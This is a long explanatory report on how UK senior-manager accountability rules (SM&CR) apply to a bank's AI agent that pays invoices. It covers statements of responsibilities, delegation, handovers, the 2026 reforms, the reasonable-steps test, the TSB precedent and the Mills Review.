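The two regulators also have different rules on dividing responsibilities. The PRA lets senior managers share one of its prescribed responsibilities but not split it into parts. If two people at the invented bank shared the outsourcing responsibility, both would answer for the language model contract, even if only one of them had dealt with the supplier. The FCA lets firms split its financial crime responsibility where there is a good reason, normally only in larger firms and between no more than two people. As an exception to its usual approach to functions, the PRA lets a bank split SMF24 between up to three equally senior people, such as a chief operating officer and a chief information officer. If one reports to the other, only the more senior should hold it.

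### A sample entry, and a vague one

The following invented entry could go in the head of payments' statement of responsibilities:

> **Overall responsibility for business payments, including the invoice agent**
>
> [Name] is responsible for every payment the bank initiates from business customers' accounts, whether staff or software initiate it, including payments by the AI agent that reads customers' invoices. [Name] is also responsible for deciding what the bank uses the agent for and which customers may use it, for setting the limits within which it may pay without human approval, and for the team that approves larger payments and reviews the others. The role includes suspending the agent, deciding when it may restart, correcting wrong payments and reporting to the board on the agent's performance. The head of operations (SMF24) is responsible for the agent's software, security and access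 to payment systems, for changes to any of these, and for overseeing the company that supplies the language model, and may also suspend the agent. The customer services director (SMF3) is responsible for deciding whether a customer's loss was an unauthorised payment or push payment fraud.

The last paragraph is there because the bank can save money by choosing one classification over the other. Anything this entry assigns to a colleague must also appear in that colleague's statement, or the bank will have created a gap in responsibility.

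The entry leaves out the £10,000 figure, which would soon go out of date and belongs in a dated internal record. It also leaves out how the head of payments will monitor the agent, because the PRA wants these statements to describe what a person is responsible for, not how they do the job. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and warns that much shorter text will often lack enough detail, except at smaller and simpler firms. A real entry would need more about the rest of the payments business.

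A vaguer statement might read, "Responsible for payments strategy and innovation, with oversight of AI initiatives as appropriate." If the agent then pays £90,000 against forged invoices, the head of payments can argue that a service in daily use is no longer an "initiative", or that "oversight" meant sitting on a committee. The head of operations, whose statement mentions only "technology", can reply that the software worked because it accurately read the text of the forged invoices. Neither statement shows who decided that 60 payments could leave the bank before anyone looked at them. The PRA considers statements that read like generic job descriptions inconsistent with the spirit of the regime.

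Even a good entry is only evidence of who was responsible for an activity. Responsibility is a question of fact, and the PRA can look beyond the documents. If emails show that the head of operations set the payment limit, the sample entry will not protect that manager. The PRA can act against one senior manager, several or none.

### What delegation moves

The head of payments will delegate the work of watching 4,000 payments a day. A product manager might handle the agent's settings while a team leader runs the reviews. Both have the authority to make daily decisions and their own duties under the conduct rules, but the head of payments keeps overall responsibility. The PRA expects senior managers to arrange delegation properly and then manage and monitor it, so appointing a capable product manager and never asking for a report would not be enough.

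Similar reasoning applies to suppliers. When a firm relies on someone at an outside company to perform a function, the FCA gives the firm two main choices. The firm can appoint that person and have them approved as a senior manager, or it can make one of its own senior managers responsible for supervising them. The first choice makes little sense for a language model that thousands of companies use, because nobody at the supplier is running the invented bank's payments, so the responsibility falls to a senior manager inside the bank. The PRA lists failure to monitor an outsourced service as an example of when it might discipline executives.

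### Why there is no senior manager for AI

The regime assigns people to businesses, such as payments, and to functions that serve the whole firm, such as risk or technology. All of them may use AI as a tool. An agent that pays invoices and a model that sets mortgage rates can harm customers in quite different ways. A single head of AI would have to answer for decisions in businesses they did not run, and the managers who did run them would have an excuse to avoid responsibility.

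Creating a formal senior manager function for AI has some supporters and some merit. One person would see every agent in the bank and could notice, for example, that three departments depended on the same supplier. A bank can already get most of this benefit by making a senior manager responsible for firm-wide AI standards, provided that this does not dilute anyone's prescribed responsibilities. The UK government concluded in April 2026 that the regulators can already change the number of functions themselves, so creating a new one would not need an Act of Parliament.

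The FCA expects an SMF18 holder to be the most senior individual reporting to the board on their area. A "chief AI officer" who reports to the head of operations does not have overall responsibility, whatever their title, and the bank should not present that person to regulators as the agent's owner.

### When the manager leaves and the agent stays

The duty of responsibility covers any senior manager who was responsible for the activity when the breach occurred, including those who have since left. It also covers failing to stop a continuing breach. If the old head of payments set a reckless limit and the new one left it in place for a year, the PRA could question both.

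The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager, by the day they start, the information they could reasonably expect to need. This includes possible breaches and any concerns regulators have raised. The FCA wants judgement and opinion as well as facts, and an assessment of what to deal with first. It suggests, but does not require, a handover certificate from the predecessor.

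For the invoice agent, the handover should cover:

- its current limits, with the reasons for them and any requests to raise them
- wrong payments and near misses, including ones that cost nothing
- changes the supplier has made or announced
- unresolved refund disputes and audit findings
- who can switch the agent off, and when they last tested this
- anything about it that worries the departing manager

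The last item may be the most useful because it is probably not written down anywhere else. The same rule applies when the agent moves from one senior manager to another, even if neither leaves the firm. The FCA also asks firms to consider similar handovers for other managers. For an agent, a product manager who has spent two years adjusting its instructions may be harder to replace than the head of payments.

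A sudden departure is harder to manage. If a vacancy is temporary or reasonably unforeseen, a bank can fill the role for 12 weeks without approval. Since April 2026, the bank has only had to apply for approval within those 12 weeks, and the stand-in can stay until the regulators decide. By law they have up to three months, although the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a median of 28 days for recent cases. If the regulators took the full three months, the agent could make about 500,000 payments, worth £750 million, before they approved the new manager who answers for it.

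The stand-in must follow the conduct rules for senior managers, but the duty of responsibility applies only to approved senior managers. The FCA also lets the bank give the absent manager's overall responsibilities to another employee who is not a senior manager. The invented bank would do better to temporarily assign responsibility for the agent to an existing senior manager, such as the head of operations, and record the date of the change.

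### What changed in 2026

The FCA and PRA published their final rules on 22 April 2026, the same day the Treasury published its plans for legislation. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) staggered its changes over three dates.

| When | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | Both regulators relaxed the 12-week rule and gave firms up to six months to send in updated statements and maps. The FCA issued guidance on who should hold its prescribed responsibilities, when to split them and who needs SMF18 |
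| 10 July 2026 | SMF18 holders at FCA-only firms became able to hold any prescribed responsibility. The FCA raised some of the financial thresholds for enhanced firms by 30% and removed overlapping certifications, about 15% of certified roles. Both regulators updated application forms |
| 1 September 2026 | Some new FCA guidance on conduct rules took effect, in line with its rules on non-financial misconduct |
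| No date; needs an Act | The Treasury's planned changes. Besides needing fewer approvals, firms could ask for time-limited or conditional ones, and the regulators' deadline for decisions would fall from three months to two |

The six-month allowance matters most for an agent. A firm that changes a statement several times within the period need only send the latest version. Suppose the head of payments hands responsibility for the agent to the head of operations in May and takes it back in July, and the bank submits its statements in September. The regulators may never receive the version that applied in June. If the £90,000 loss happened that month, they would have to rely on the bank's own records to see who was responsible. The bank must still keep its documents up to date at all times, so it should date and retain every version.

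The higher thresholds will let some firms avoid enhanced status, so they will not need a map or an explicit owner for every area. But a fast-growing investment firm just below the threshold might well want to use agents.

In April, the FCA expected to consult on a second phase of reform later in the year. The UK government said the regulators would consult once it had introduced the legislation. A bank allocating responsibility for an agent now should not wait for that consultation.

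### Payment companies outside the regime

The April reforms left companies with only a payment or e-money licence outside the regime, because the FCA's changes apply only to firms already in it. The Treasury's April response included no proposal for these companies. The Treasury has consulted separately on bringing in appointed representatives, businesses that operate under another firm's authorisation, and has decided not to apply the regime to exchanges and clearing houses for now.

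At these companies, the firm itself answers to the FCA, which can fine it, restrict its business or cancel its authorisation. Its directors and the managers of its payment business must satisfy the FCA that they are suitable. An officer can be prosecuted if the company commits an offence under the payment or e-money regulations with their consent or through their neglect. An agent paying the wrong supplier would not normally be an offence. Directors also owe duties under company law, mainly to the company and not to its customers.

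The people who run payment companies can face consequences, but no rule requires a company to record in advance which of them answers for an agent. After a serious loss, the FCA would have to work out from minutes and emails who had set the payment limit. A payment company can voluntarily adopt statements of responsibilities and a responsibilities map, and a bank that relies on a payment company could make this a condition of the contract.

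The invented bank could also move its agent into a subsidiary that has only a payment licence. The agent would read the same invoices and make the same 4,000 payments a day, but the person running it might no longer need approval as a senior manager. The bank's senior managers would still answer for the decision to rely on the subsidiary, but probably not for a limit the subsidiary set by itself.

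## Showing that a senior manager took reasonable steps

Suppose the FCA investigates the £90,000 that the invented bank's agent sent to a fraudster, and the bank's documents show that the head of payments answered for the agent. To penalise that manager, the FCA must still prove that the bank broke a rule and that the manager did less to avoid the breach than one could reasonably expect of someone in that job.

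### Three routes to a personal penalty

Under section 66 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA or the PRA can act against an individual who is guilty of misconduct, if it considers this appropriate in all the circumstances. Sections 66A and 66B define misconduct for the FCA and the PRA respectively, in nearly identical words. An individual can be guilty of it by:

- breaking one of the regulator's conduct rules
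- being knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm
- being the senior manager responsible for an activity in which the firm committed a breach, and not taking reasonable steps to avoid it

The last of these is the duty of responsibility. A manager is "knowingly concerned" in a breach only if they knew the facts that made it up, so the term would rarely fit a manager who was surprised by the agent's actions.

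The regulator can fine the manager any amount it considers appropriate, publish a statement of the misconduct, or suspend or restrict the manager's approval. For recent misconduct, it must begin proceedings within six years of the day it first knew of the misconduct or could reasonably have inferred it. That day may come long after the payments, so the bank should keep its records about the agent for well over six years. A manager who disagrees with the decision can refer it to a tribunal.

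### What the regulator has to prove

Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its guidance on penalties, confirms that the burden of proof is on the regulator.

A wrong payment is a breach only if the firm broke a requirement imposed by or under the 2000 Act, or by a few other listed regulations. The Payment Services Regulations, which contain the refund rule for unauthorised payments, are not on the list, although they apply the disciplinary sections in modified form. The FCA would more likely rely on its own rule that a firm must take reasonable care to maintain suitable systems and controls. If the bank's controls were sound and one misread invoice still got through, the bank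 might owe a refund without having broken that rule.

The bank might also admit a breach simply to end the investigation. Under the FCA's guidance, a senior manager is not bound by findings in proceedings they took no part in, so the head of payments could still argue that the bank had complied.

To establish responsibility, the regulator must show that, at the time of the breach, the person was managing one of the activities involved. This can be true of more than one senior manager. If a software fault contributed to the loss, for example, it might also be true of the head of operations.

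To decide whether a senior manager took reasonable steps, the FCA compares them with a competent senior manager at that time, in the same position and with the same responsibilities. "At that time" is meant to exclude hindsight. The comparison is difficult when an agent pays people unsupervised, because hardly any UK firms allow this in 2026. The FCA could argue that a competent manager would have waited before using such an agent, and the head of payments could reply that there was no established practice to fall short of.

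### The presumption that never took effect

Parliament originally chose a harsher test for banks. Under the 2013 legislation, once the regulator had shown a breach in a senior manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. This "presumption of responsibility", or reverse burden of proof, was due to start with the rest of the regime on 7 March 2016.

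The government abandoned the reversed burden of proof five months earlier. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) gives proportionality as the main reason. The government had decided to extend the regime from about 900 firms to nearly 60,000 others, most of them much smaller and simpler than a bank. It thought the reversed burden was too heavy for these firms and for credit unions, which often rely on volunteers as senior managers.

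This is a good reason to spare a credit union but a weaker one to spare a large bank. The Treasury answered that a single rule would be fairer and would stop groups from exploiting differences between their regulated companies. The industry had also objected in principle, and the Building Societies Association's *Bank of England Strengthening Accountability Brief* welcomed the change because the reversed burden was "contrary to the notion of fair justice".

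The Treasury did not bring the presumption into force when the regime began, and Parliament then rewrote the test. The new version took effect on 10 May 2016 under *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2016*. Both versions require the same conduct from a manager, but the difference between them matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody can establish why the bank chose a £10,000 limit, the head of payments would have lost under the presumption but may not lose under the present law.

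### What the regulators weigh

The FCA lists 18 considerations for judging reasonable steps and says there may be others. The table applies some of them to the invoice agent.

| What the FCA considers | A question it might ask |
|---|---|
| Care with the available information, and a reasonable conclusion | Did the head of payments read the test results before setting the limit? |
| Corroborating and challenging information | Did anyone check the supplier's accuracy figure against the bank's own invoices? |
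| Delegating to a suitable person and overseeing them | Did the product manager have the skill and seniority to halt the agent? |
| Seeking explanations, or independent expert opinion | Who explained the model's weaknesses to a manager who is not a technologist? |
| Assessing risk before expanding | What did the bank check before it added more customers? |
| Monitoring highly profitable or unusual activity | Did the monthly report cover wrong payments as well as savings? |
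| Dealing with suspected problems in good time | How long did the bank take to fix the fault behind the first near miss? |
| Time in the role and quality of the handover | Had the head of payments inherited the agent a week earlier? |

The PRA's guidance for banks is similar, and includes reviewing an area when taking it over, questioning management information and following up problems. In its one published case about supplier oversight, described below, the PRA asked whether the manager's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. That wording leaves room for judgement, so one competent head of payments might set the limit at £2,000 and another at £10,000, and both could be acting reasonably if they had considered what might go wrong.

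### The conduct rules for senior managers

Senior managers also have four conduct rules of their own. Two require them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, by the law firm Doyle Clayton, sets out the other two. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively, and must disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

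The delegation rule doesn't fit an agent well because software is not an "appropriate person". It is simpler to treat the agent as something the head of payments must control, and to apply the delegation rule to the product manager who looks after it. A bank would gain nothing under either rule by describing the agent as a "digital colleague" to whom it had delegated payments.

These conduct rules overlap heavily with the duty of responsibility, but a regulator can bring a conduct rule case without separately proving that the firm committed a breach. However, the FCA says it will discipline someone under the conduct rules only if they were personally culpable, meaning that they acted deliberately or below a reasonable standard, and not merely because something failed in their area. The FCA's guidance does not extend those two assurances to the duty of responsibility, although a manager who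 took reasonable steps is not liable under that duty anyway.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The closest precedent is an IT failure at TSB in April 2018, which did not involve AI. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority personally fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances (*Final Notice*, 2023).

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, had been running on IT systems rented from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB. As an SMF18 holder at TSB, he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS.

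SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, 11 of them for critical or important work. One warning came when some services, including faster payments and the mobile app, moved to the new platform early and had problems. An October 2017 report, which Abarca helped to produce, found that testing had missed some of the defects responsible. The same month, the chief risk officer's report to the board raised a concern that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to SABIS's services.

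On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. It said three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready, and it expected the fourth to confirm too. That confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its option of staying on a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

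On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it, though they did include a 972-page memorandum. TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Customers' data moved successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. TSB took until December to resolve the problems.

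The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had broken the conduct rule on regulatory compliance because he did not take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing adequately. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. It set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his relevant income of £777,357, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

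The notice does not include a list of questions he should have asked, but its findings suggest these:

- Which tests had SABIS completed, what were the results, and what would happen if the remaining ones failed?
- What exactly had the critical subcontractors confirmed, and had SABIS checked it?
- Had SABIS fixed the causes of the earlier failures, and could the same weaknesses affect the services still to move?
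- Had anything changed between the letter of 5 April and the board's decision on 18 April?

The invented bank's head of operations, who oversees the supplier of the language model, could ask almost all of these questions. Like SABIS's letter, a supplier's statement that its model is "suitable for payments" is a prediction, and the supplier can change the model after making it.

The comparison with TSB has limits. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and was building a platform for it, but a language model company with thousands of customers may refuse to answer one bank's questions. A bank can also switch off an agent, while TSB could not realistically return to its old system. And since Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. But if a supplier refused to answer, a manager would still have to find out in another way or give the agent less to do.

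### Few cases, and apparently none about AI

Regulators appear to have concluded no cases under the duty of responsibility, and no published case against a senior manager seems to concern an AI system. The well-known fines were for breaches of conduct rules. They include Abarca's and the £642,430 fine that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

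Investigations have been more common than penalties. In a note on the Abarca case, the law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022. Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years. The figure does not show how many of the investigations involved the duty of responsibility, or how the investigations ended.

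The list is probably short partly because the conduct rules offer an easier route with much of the same evidence. The lack of cases is therefore little comfort to the head of payments, since a regulator that wanted to make an example of a badly run agent could use a rule it has already used.

### The same loss with two sets of records

Suppose the bank has a check that should stop the agent from paying a familiar supplier at a new account number. The check breaks after a software update, the agent pays 60 forged invoices, and the FCA finds that the bank's controls were inadequate. The head of payments was responsible for the activity, so the remaining question is whether they took reasonable steps.

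In the first version, the head of payments can produce:

- a paper from before the launch that compares three payment limits, estimates the losses under each and records the risk team's objections
- results from 2,000 of the bank's old invoices and 100 forgeries, six of which the agent paid, with a decision to add the account number check as a result
- the supplier's incomplete answer about how it would announce changes to the model, and a decision to repeat the tests weekly because of it
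- monthly reports on wrong payments, with the head of payments' questions and dated replies
- an email from June about a near miss, and evidence that the team fixed the cause within four days

The operations team released the faulty update two days before the fraud, without telling anyone in payments. The next weekly test, due the day after the fraud, would have found the fault. Testing weekly was a defensible choice, though the gap may look bad in hindsight. The regulator would probably be unable to show that the head of payments failed to take reasonable steps, and would turn to the head of operations.

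In the second version, the file contains a slide with the supplier's claim that the agent reads 98% of invoices correctly, but no explanation of the £10,000 limit. The monthly reports cover only volume and savings. In April, a clerk wrote that the agent had paid three invoices with suspicious new account numbers, and the head of payments replied, "Let's pick this up next quarter." The service then grew from 1,000 payments a day to 4,000.

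These records would probably not satisfy the test, and the FCA would not need an expert on language models to show why. If the 98% figure is right, the agent misreads 80 invoices a day. If each error sends an average-sized payment to the wrong place, the firm misdirects £120,000 a day. A competent manager would have done this calculation and asked what happened to those payments. The clerk's email is more damaging because it shows that the head of payments knew of a suspected problem, put off dealing with it and then let the service expand.

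A manager might also have asked the right questions in conversation and written nothing down. The law does not require written proof, and colleagues could support the manager's account. But the FCA would compare that account with minutes, emails and telephone recordings, and the absence of any trace would itself be evidence. Writing down more does not always help, as TSB's 972-page memorandum showed. A one-page note of what the manager asked, what they were told and what they changed would be more useful.

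### "I could not have predicted what the model would do"

This defence is partly right. Nobody can predict exactly how a language model will read every invoice, and the reasonable-steps test does not require a manager to have known what no competent manager knew at the time. If fraudsters used a technique that nobody outside their circle knew, the head of payments could fairly say that reasonable testing would not have included it.

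But a manager can guard against a type of failure without predicting each instance of it. Banks cannot predict which borrowers will default, yet they still limit how much each one can borrow. It is common knowledge that a model may misread a document or accept a forged one. So the manager's defence is much stronger for the first forged invoice than for the sixtieth, because a firm can notice an unusual run of payments without knowing why the model made them.

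The law firm Addleshaw Goddard offers a harder example in a 2026 article. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, despite imperfect safeguards and advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same outcome as before, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager was not personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable under the current rules.

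The firm's argument seems right about the decision to launch, at least if the manager had no reason to expect so many serious failures, but it is less convincing about what happened after launch. A 5% failure rate at the invented bank would mean 200 bad payments on the first day, and the manager would need to explain why the agent was still running on the second. The argument also relies on the FCA's guidance about personal culpability under the conduct rules. A manager facing the duty of responsibility would instead have to argue that they took reasonable steps.

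Some managers may say that they could not understand the model. Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a supplier keeps its model's workings secret, and that expert advice takes time and money. This is a good reason not to expect every head of payments to become an AI specialist, but it does not explain why a manager who could not assess the agent let it pay up to £10,000 at a time. A competent manager could have started with a £500 limit, or kept the clerks until someone could explain the risk well enough to justify a higher one.

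## What UK supervisors have said, and whether the rules suffice

Throughout 2026, UK regulators maintained that the SM&CR already covers firms' use of AI. They said much less about how a senior manager can comply with it when an agent acts without asking anyone. The head of payments at the invented bank may know they answer for the agent but not how much testing and monitoring the FCA would consider enough.

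### MPs ask for guidance by the end of the year

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability, including the level of assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. According to Addleshaw Goddard, MPs had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that worry about personal liability might be slowing adoption in some areas.

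The head of payments most needs to know what level of assurance is required. If the agent misreads one invoice in 100, it makes 40 mistakes a day. At one in 10,000, it makes about two in a five-day week. The head of payments could insist on the lower rate before launch, or accept the higher one and reduce the payment limit. They also need to know whether the supplier's own tests count towards the required assurance.

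According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about pricing models, Mills raised a related question at the start of the review for the FCA: what does "reasonable steps" mean when a firm's model contains components the firm did not build and updates on a schedule it did not approve? Mills left the question open. At the invented bank, a head of payments who approved the agent in March could be answering by June for a language model that nobody at the bank has tested.

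The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied to the MPs on 16 April. All three rejected the committee's charge of taking a "wait and see" approach (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). They argued that existing rules apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the replies in more detail. The FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how its framework applies to AI, including the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR.

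That was a limited answer on accountability. Mills notes that agentic AI was effectively absent from industry surveys two years before the review, so a 2024 document had little experience of agents making payments to draw on. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, had asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The PRA had also included AI adoption in its supervisory priorities for the year.

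### Why Mills finds the regime workable up to level 3

The Mills Review, published in July, gave the fullest official analysis of the SM&CR and agents. Mills received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the regime's basic model of accountability. Mills agreed with the firms, but assessed the regime separately at each level of the autonomy spectrum. The last column of the table below applies that assessment to the invented bank.

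| Level | Mills's assessment | What the head of payments could show an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Works, because a person directly oversees each task | The clerk who read the invoice and paid it |
| 2. Collaborator | Works, because responsibility stays clear when people and AI share the work | The clerk who edited the payment list |
| 3. Consultant | Works, but people may need to challenge the AI's output effectively | The clerk who accepted the software's recommendation |
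| 4. Approver | More complex, because overseeing the process gets harder | The payment limit, and the approvals above it |
| 5. Observer | Under pressure, because firms will struggle to show meaningful human control | The limit, the test results and the agent's log |

At the first three levels, somebody at the bank decided to make each payment and can explain why. The senior manager's job is to choose, train and supervise those people, which is the kind of management the regime was designed to judge. At level 5, nobody decided on the individual payment, so an investigator has to work backwards from the log to the people who chose the agent and its limits. The log is weaker evidence than a clerk's account, because the reasons a language model gives for an action may not be what produced it.

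Mills says the strain arises because people cannot fully see how a model reached its output (opacity) and because a model can become less reliable when conditions change (drift). If suppliers adopted a new invoice layout, for instance, the agent could make more mistakes even though nobody had altered it. Mills warns that without guidance, the regulator might be unable to identify who was in fact responsible, and the responsible person might be unable to exercise meaningful control.

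This seems right, but the table uses the description of level 3 in which a human makes the decision. If the human only gives guidance, as in the review's other description, perhaps nobody decided on the payment, and the regime would come under strain one level earlier than Mills suggests.

The table also describes accountability as clear even at level 5, although the accompanying text warns that the regulator may not be able to find the responsible person. Both can be true, because the statement of responsibilities may clearly name the head of payments when someone in operations, or nobody in particular, made the decision that caused the loss.

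Mills thinks better technology could relieve some of the pressure if future models are less opaque or firms get better tools for checking them. The review also makes a good argument for keeping individuals accountable in the meantime. If banks are competing to adopt AI, one of them may come to treat fines as a cost of growth, but its senior managers are less likely to see a personal penalty that way.

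However, the Mills review concludes that certain regulatory frameworks will need to adapt as systems move beyond level 4. It also recommends that the FCA develop its own supervisory AI only as far as the approver level, so that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. A bank that ran payments at level 5 would be giving AI more autonomy than the review recommends for the FCA.

### What the human in the loop can see

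Many firms first respond to these worries by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the AI does. Mills says this will not be enough by itself, and that firms must be clear about what the person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they escalate a problem. Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden similarly advise, in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, that merely asserting that a person remains in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime.

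Suppose that 200 of the invented bank's 4,000 daily payments exceed £10,000, and one employee approves them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that employee has under two and a half minutes for each. How much good the approval does depends on what is on the screen:

- If it shows only the payee, account number and amount that the agent extracted, the employee cannot tell whether the agent misread the invoice.
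- If it also shows the original invoice, the employee can catch a misread digit but will probably miss a good forgery.
- If it adds the account number the bank used the last time it paid this supplier, the employee has a fair chance of catching both.

The bank could describe all three arrangements as human approval, but only the last gives the employee much chance of stopping fraud. Even that arrangement would not have prevented the £90,000 loss in the earlier example, because the 60 forged invoices averaged £1,500 and never reached an approver.

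Mills says human review can also weaken when reviewers have too much to do or come to rely too readily on the model. An employee who has approved 10,000 payments in a row without finding a mistake is unlikely to read the next one closely. The head of payments should know how often the approver rejects a payment. If the approver never does, the agent may be excellent or the approver may have stopped checking, and the bank needs to find out which.

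Mills expects firms to automate tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls over actions that are valuable or important to the customer. Invoice payments are hard to classify this way because they are very routine, but the bank may never recover money that has reached a fraudster.

### The October examples and the MPs' request

In July, the FCA said it had been asking firms what was working well, what they found difficult and where they wanted more clarity. On 19 October it released the results as a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from discussions with firms, supervisory work and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's support.

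Published examples give the head of payments some idea of what competent managers elsewhere do, which is otherwise hard to find out because so few firms let agents make payments unsupervised. A manager whose agent fails in 2027 will also find it hard to justify a practice that the FCA criticised in examples published in 2026.

But a collection of examples falls short of the comprehensive guidance the MPs requested. They asked what level of assurance the regulator expects, and managers can only infer that from examples. If an example described a bank's weekly model testing as good practice, the head of payments would still not know whether monthly testing was unreasonable.

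Examples also have a different legal status from guidance. When someone follows general guidance in the FCA's Handbook, in the circumstances it was written for, the FCA treats them as having complied with the rule that the guidance explains. Case studies and speeches only illustrate ways of complying, so a manager who copied a good example would have a decent argument but not the same protection. The FCA's November page on agentic AI did not change this, since it mainly restated that firms and senior managers remain responsible.

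### Whether "reasonable steps" is too vague

Several law firms regard the "reasonable steps" standard as unfinished. CMS says how the standard applies is still an open question after the Mills Review, even though respondents did not want AI-specific rules. Freshfields links the strain that Mills found at the higher levels to the Treasury Committee's request for guidance. Addleshaw Goddard argues that existing guidance and past cases give only part of the answer, because most of them predate firms' use of AI to replace human decisions.

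Addleshaw Goddard also asks how responsibility would extend to people less directly involved in a failure, such as a supplier's software engineers, an operations employee who did not understand the tool, a senior manager in another department who did understand it, and a manager who approved the tool but was not responsible for its later performance. The duty of responsibility can deal fairly well with the manager who approved the tool, because it depends on who was responsible when the breach occurred. It is of little use for the engineers, who work outside the regulated firm.

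The first argument for keeping the present rules is that the SM&CR never required senior managers to make every decision themselves. A head of lending does not read every loan application, and banks used software to approve loans long before language models existed. Firms told Mills that senior managers should remain accountable and exercise that accountability through systems, controls and oversight. Mills adds that putting AI into a loan assessment that was already automatic does not change the human role.

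Open-ended standards are also common in law. English courts judge doctors partly by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did, without needing a complete list of reasonable treatments. That works because there are many doctors and a long record of what they do. For agents that act with little human involvement, the comparison group is about two firms in the Bank of England's survey. The critics are therefore right that managers lack something they would normally have, but they lack established practice more than a definition.

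Uncertainty does harm, but some of the caution it produces may be useful. If fear of a penalty stops a manager from launching an agent they do not understand, the regime is working as intended. But uncertainty probably deters careful managers more than careless ones, who never consider how much testing is enough. A careful manager who cannot tell how much is enough may delay a useful service.

A long rulebook would not solve this. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, in the months it took to write the review, so detailed technical requirements could be out of date within a year. Short answers to a few recurring questions would last longer:

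- May a manager rely on a supplier's test results, and what should they do if the supplier will not share them?
- Does the bank have to repeat its tests after every change to the model, or only after changes that could affect payments?
- What share of the payments that nobody approved should someone check afterwards?
- If a second AI system monitors the agent, how much of its output must a person read?

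### The risk of blaming someone who had no control

A deeper objection is that naming a person may only provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the system's reputation and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

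One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts concentrated on these, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice for that situation.

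At the invented bank, the employee who approves 200 payments a day is in the pilots' position. If a forged invoice for £12,000 gets through, the log will show that this employee clicked "approve". The conduct rules apply to them personally, and the bank may find it convenient to treat the loss as one person's carelessness. The head of payments, by contrast, chose the agent, decided how many approvals one employee would handle and could have stopped the service. Holding that manager accountable moves the blame up towards someone with control, so the SM&CR partly remedies the problem Elish describes.

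It can also recreate the problem higher up. Suppose the board insists on launching the agent by January, refuses to pay for more approvers and makes a newly promoted manager answer for it, with the title but little of the power. If the person named in the statement of responsibilities can't lower the payment limit or switch the agent off without asking anyone, the bank has probably named the wrong person. A manager in this position should put their objections in writing, and may have to refuse the responsibility.

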